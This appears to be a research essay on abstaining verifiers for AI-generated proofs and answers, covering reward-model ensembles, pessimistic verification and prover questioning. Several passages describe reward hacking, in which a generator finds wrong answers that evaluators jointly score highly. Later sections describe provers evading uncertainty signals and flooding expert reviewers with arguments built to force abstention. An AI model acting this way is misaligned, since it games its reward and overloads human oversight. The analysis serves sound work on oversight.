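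A verifier often has to give a verdict before it sees the next argument. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner in this position. In each round it receives either an ordinary input or one that an adversary has inserted, and isn't told which. It predicts or abstains, then learns the true label. Its total error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs, so abstaining on an inserted input adds no error.

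Abstaining helps a great deal with classifiers that label a number positive when it is above some cut-off. Without it, an adversary can force a learner to make unlimited mistakes on them. A learner that abstains between the largest known negative and the smallest known positive never makes a mistake, and each new label can only shrink that gap. Over 10,000 ordinary inputs, it abstains on fewer than 20 on average, however many numbers the adversary inserts.

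For a class of VC dimension d, Goel and colleagues give a learner whose total error over T rounds grows no faster than d² log T, given the distribution of ordinary inputs. When that distribution is unknown, their error bound for classes of VC dimension 1 grows like √(T log T), and they have a similar bound for rectangles. When T rises from 10,000 to a million, log T increases by half, while √(T log T) becomes about twelve times as large.

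### Do the conditions hold for arguments?

All these guarantees assume a known class that contains a classifier that labels every input correctly. The class must also be simple, with a VC dimension much smaller than the number of labelled examples. For formal proofs, a proof checker already gives the right labels, so there is nothing to learn. For informal arguments, nobody knows a simple class that contains such a classifier. The class of large neural networks might contain one, but it is far from simple. If its VC dimension were a billion, keeping the second term of Kalai and Kanade's bound near 0.03 would take about three trillion labelled arguments.

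Even that class might not contain c, partly because graders disagree about which arguments are correct. Suppose the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee that its error rate on test inputs and its abstention rate on ordinary inputs will both be below √(η/8). In the earlier example, where two experts disagree about eight of 100 proofs, η is at least 4%, so this limit is at least about 7%.

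The required batch of unlabelled test inputs is easier to get in reward training, where the generator produces many arguments at each step and the verifier could process them all before giving any rewards. It might then detect that 300 out of 1,000 proofs rely on the same obscure lemma. A referee with a single manuscript has no batch to compare it with. Small batches also weaken the guarantee, no matter how many labelled examples the learner has.

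A more serious difficulty is that the limit on abstentions covers only inputs from the same source as the training data. As a generator learns, its arguments move away from that source. A correct proof by a new method and a wrong proof that uses a new trick are both unfamiliar, and the theory allows the verifier to abstain on both. The verifier could then stay safe during training by abstaining on almost everything new, but it would stop rewarding progress unless somebody kept labelling new arguments.

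Goel and colleagues' learner receives new labels, but for a verifier, somebody would have to determine c after every round. They note that, when the distribution is known, the learner can do without labels on rounds where it abstains. It still needs them on rounds where it predicts, because it learns from its mistakes. Most organisations would instead send experts only the cases on which the verifier abstained. The verifier would then never be corrected for accepting a wrong argument, unless somebody also audited accepted arguments.

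### Disagreement among reward models

Without a suitable class of classifiers, builders need some other sign that a verdict is unreliable. In 2023, several groups tried using disagreement among reward models. If models trained in slightly different ways give the same answer very different scores, at least one must be wrong, so it seems prudent to lower that answer's reward.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. But when two reward models built from different language models each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks. The reward models also disagreed more as a language model trained against one of them.

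Combining the scores of five reward models, for example by subtracting their standard deviation from their mean, reduced reward hacking. This worked better when the five came from different starting models. But all five shared some errors, which their disagreement therefore could not reveal. Models trained to summarize accurately wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and an assistant trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers.

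Later researchers made such ensembles cheaper, for example by sharing most of the network or averaging the models' parameters, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the main ways of combining scores are special or approximate cases of one formula:

r̃ = −β · log( average of exp(−r/β) )

When β is very large, r̃ is the mean of the scores r, and when β is close to 0, it is the lowest score. If four models give an answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.7, but with β = 0.2 the formula gives about 0.37. If all four give 0.7, the result is 0.7 for any β. The formula therefore penalises disagreement but does not correct an error that all the models share.

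*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that combining several evaluators did not prevent collapse. Accuracy on school word problems improved at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising. The generator had apparently found wrong answers that the evaluators together scored highly.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges all score an argument 0.9. Its true quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.2 with every judge overrating it by 0.7. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases, so only information from outside the panel can distinguish them. An extra judge supplies such information only if its errors are sufficiently independent. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing a judge with something quite different, such as an exact verifier.

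Correlated errors also limit the value of additional judges. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Eight judges with ρ = 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges with that correlation is worth more than two.

### Accepting only unanimous verdicts

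A verifier can read each proof several times and accept it only if no reading finds a flaw. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They found that majority voting hardly helps, because many errors are hard to notice. If each of eight independent readings has a 30% chance of catching a flaw, a majority of them will catch it only 6% of the time, but at least one will catch it 94% of the time.

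How well the method works depends on whether the readings make the same mistakes. The table assumes that each reading independently rejects 5% of correct proofs. In the second column, each reading independently misses 30% of errors. In the third, all readings miss the same 5% of errors, and each independently misses 30% of the rest.

| Readings | Errors missed, no shared blind spot | Errors missed, 5% blind spot | Correct proofs accepted |
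|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 5.0% | 66% |
| 64 | almost none | 5.0% | 4% |

If the readings share a blind spot, adding more of them soon stops catching more errors but continues to reject more correct proofs. After eight readings, 99.9% of the errors that get through are in the blind spot, so training a prover against this verifier would reward almost no other kind of error. Independent readings are therefore most useful against careless provers.

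False rejections may be less of a problem than the table suggests. A model that reads proofs repeatedly tends to find fault with the same ones, so more of the others are accepted. Huang and colleagues also varied what each reading examined. Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 human-graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems, this raised the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

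Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of the proofs that graders had marked correct but GPT-5 had rejected. They confirmed a critical error in 9, found a minor fault in 9, and judged the objection baseless in only 2. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. A strict rule therefore leads to far fewer baseless rejections when the verifier is strong, though even the strong verifiers raised some false alarms.

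In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule after rewriting a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, this method and repeated reading of the original solutions each found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. It also found more of the known errors in a set of 100 research papers.

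These methods reject a proof after a single objection. A verifier that may abstain could instead accept when all eight readings accept, reject when all eight object, and abstain when they split. Under the table's assumptions, nearly all of the 34% of correct proofs that are not accepted unanimously would then go to a more intensive check instead of being rejected. Many wrong proofs would also go to that check, but those in the blind spot would not, because all eight readings accept them.

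### Questioning the prover

*Trust but Verify* tests a different signal, whether an answer survives questioning. The prover gives an answer and three to five supporting claims. The verifier may accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover defends that claim or changes its answer. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. In the main experiments, the verifier had up to 12 turns.

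This worked well on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the system reported 77% of its answers with high confidence, and 84.2% of those were right. Of the other answers, 52.2% were right. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, it reported only 43% of answers with high confidence, but 97.6% of those were right.

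Questioning also caught errors that repeated sampling missed. Sonnet gave the same answer all eight times to 142 questions. Of these answers, 96.3% of the 107 that survived questioning were right, compared with 77.1% of the other 35. Two signals with different weaknesses can therefore be more informative together than many copies of one, at least when the prover isn't trying to defeat both.

The results were much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields:

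| Prover | Verifier | Answers reported with high confidence | Right among these | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

With Sonnet and Haiku, the high-confidence answers were less accurate than the rest. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to Haiku's lack of knowledge. Haiku could challenge claims on subjects it partly understood, but it accepted claims it didn't understand because it couldn't produce a useful question about them. A verifier that abstained whenever it couldn't evaluate a claim would avoid this failure, but it would have to recognise which claims those were. The paper's explanation is plausible but not certain, because the table's three pairings differ in both prover and verifier.

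The researchers used an answer key to calculate the difference between the two groups, although the paper describes the collapse as a warning that requires no known answers. Someone using the system on questions without known answers would see only that Haiku had accepted 31% of the answers, and would need to audit a sample to learn that those were worse than the rest.

### What happens to the abstained cases?

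Kalai and Kanade suggest following an abstention with a more elaborate model or a person. *Trust but Verify* suggests the same but does not build this second stage, so its experiments don't show how well the whole system would work. If a verifier abstains on 2,000 of 10,000 proofs and an expert needs half an hour for each, the review takes 1,000 hours. The theory represents all this with a single number, α, which also has to include the harm done by any mistakes the expert makes. Those mistakes may be common, since the expert receives the cases that were hardest for the verifier.

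Reward training also requires choosing a reward for abstention. Suppose acceptance earns 1, rejection earns 0 and abstention earns 0.3. If a plainly written wrong proof has a 10% chance of acceptance and is otherwise rejected, it earns 0.1 on average, so the generator does better by writing something too obscure to judge. Setting the reward for abstention to 0 removes this incentive, but the generator also learns to avoid correct proofs that are unfamiliar to the verifier. Leaving abstained cases out of the update avoids both effects, but then the generator learns nothing from its most original work. An expert's verdict on these cases would provide a better reward, but training would then also favor proofs that exploit the expert's mistakes.

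A prover can evade an uncertainty signal by finding errors that don't trigger it. Training can find such errors even if the prover has no intent to deceive, because accepted errors earn more reward than errors that cause disagreement. Rejectron's guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows exactly how the algorithm abstains, but none of the practical signals has such a guarantee. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that its method assumes an honest prover and that a strategic one could defeat it. Such a prover might defeat Haiku just by basing its answer on specialised claims that Haiku can't question.

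A prover can also cause abstentions on purpose. The theory limits how many untouched inputs an adversary can make the learner reject, so in theory a flood of strange arguments can't make the verifier turn away most honest ones. But it doesn't limit how often the learner abstains on the adversary's own inputs, and the people who handle abstentions have limited time. Suppose experts can check 200 arguments a day, and honest provers normally send them 100. If an attacker adds 1,000 arguments designed to cause abstention and the experts pick cases at random, they will reach only about 18% of the honest ones.

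Rejecting the unchecked arguments preserves soundness but harms honest provers, while accepting them would give the attacker what it wants. Limiting how many abstentions each prover may cause protects honest provers better, as long as an attacker can't easily submit under many names. A laboratory training a single generator can control the number of submissions, so evasion is the greater danger in that case.
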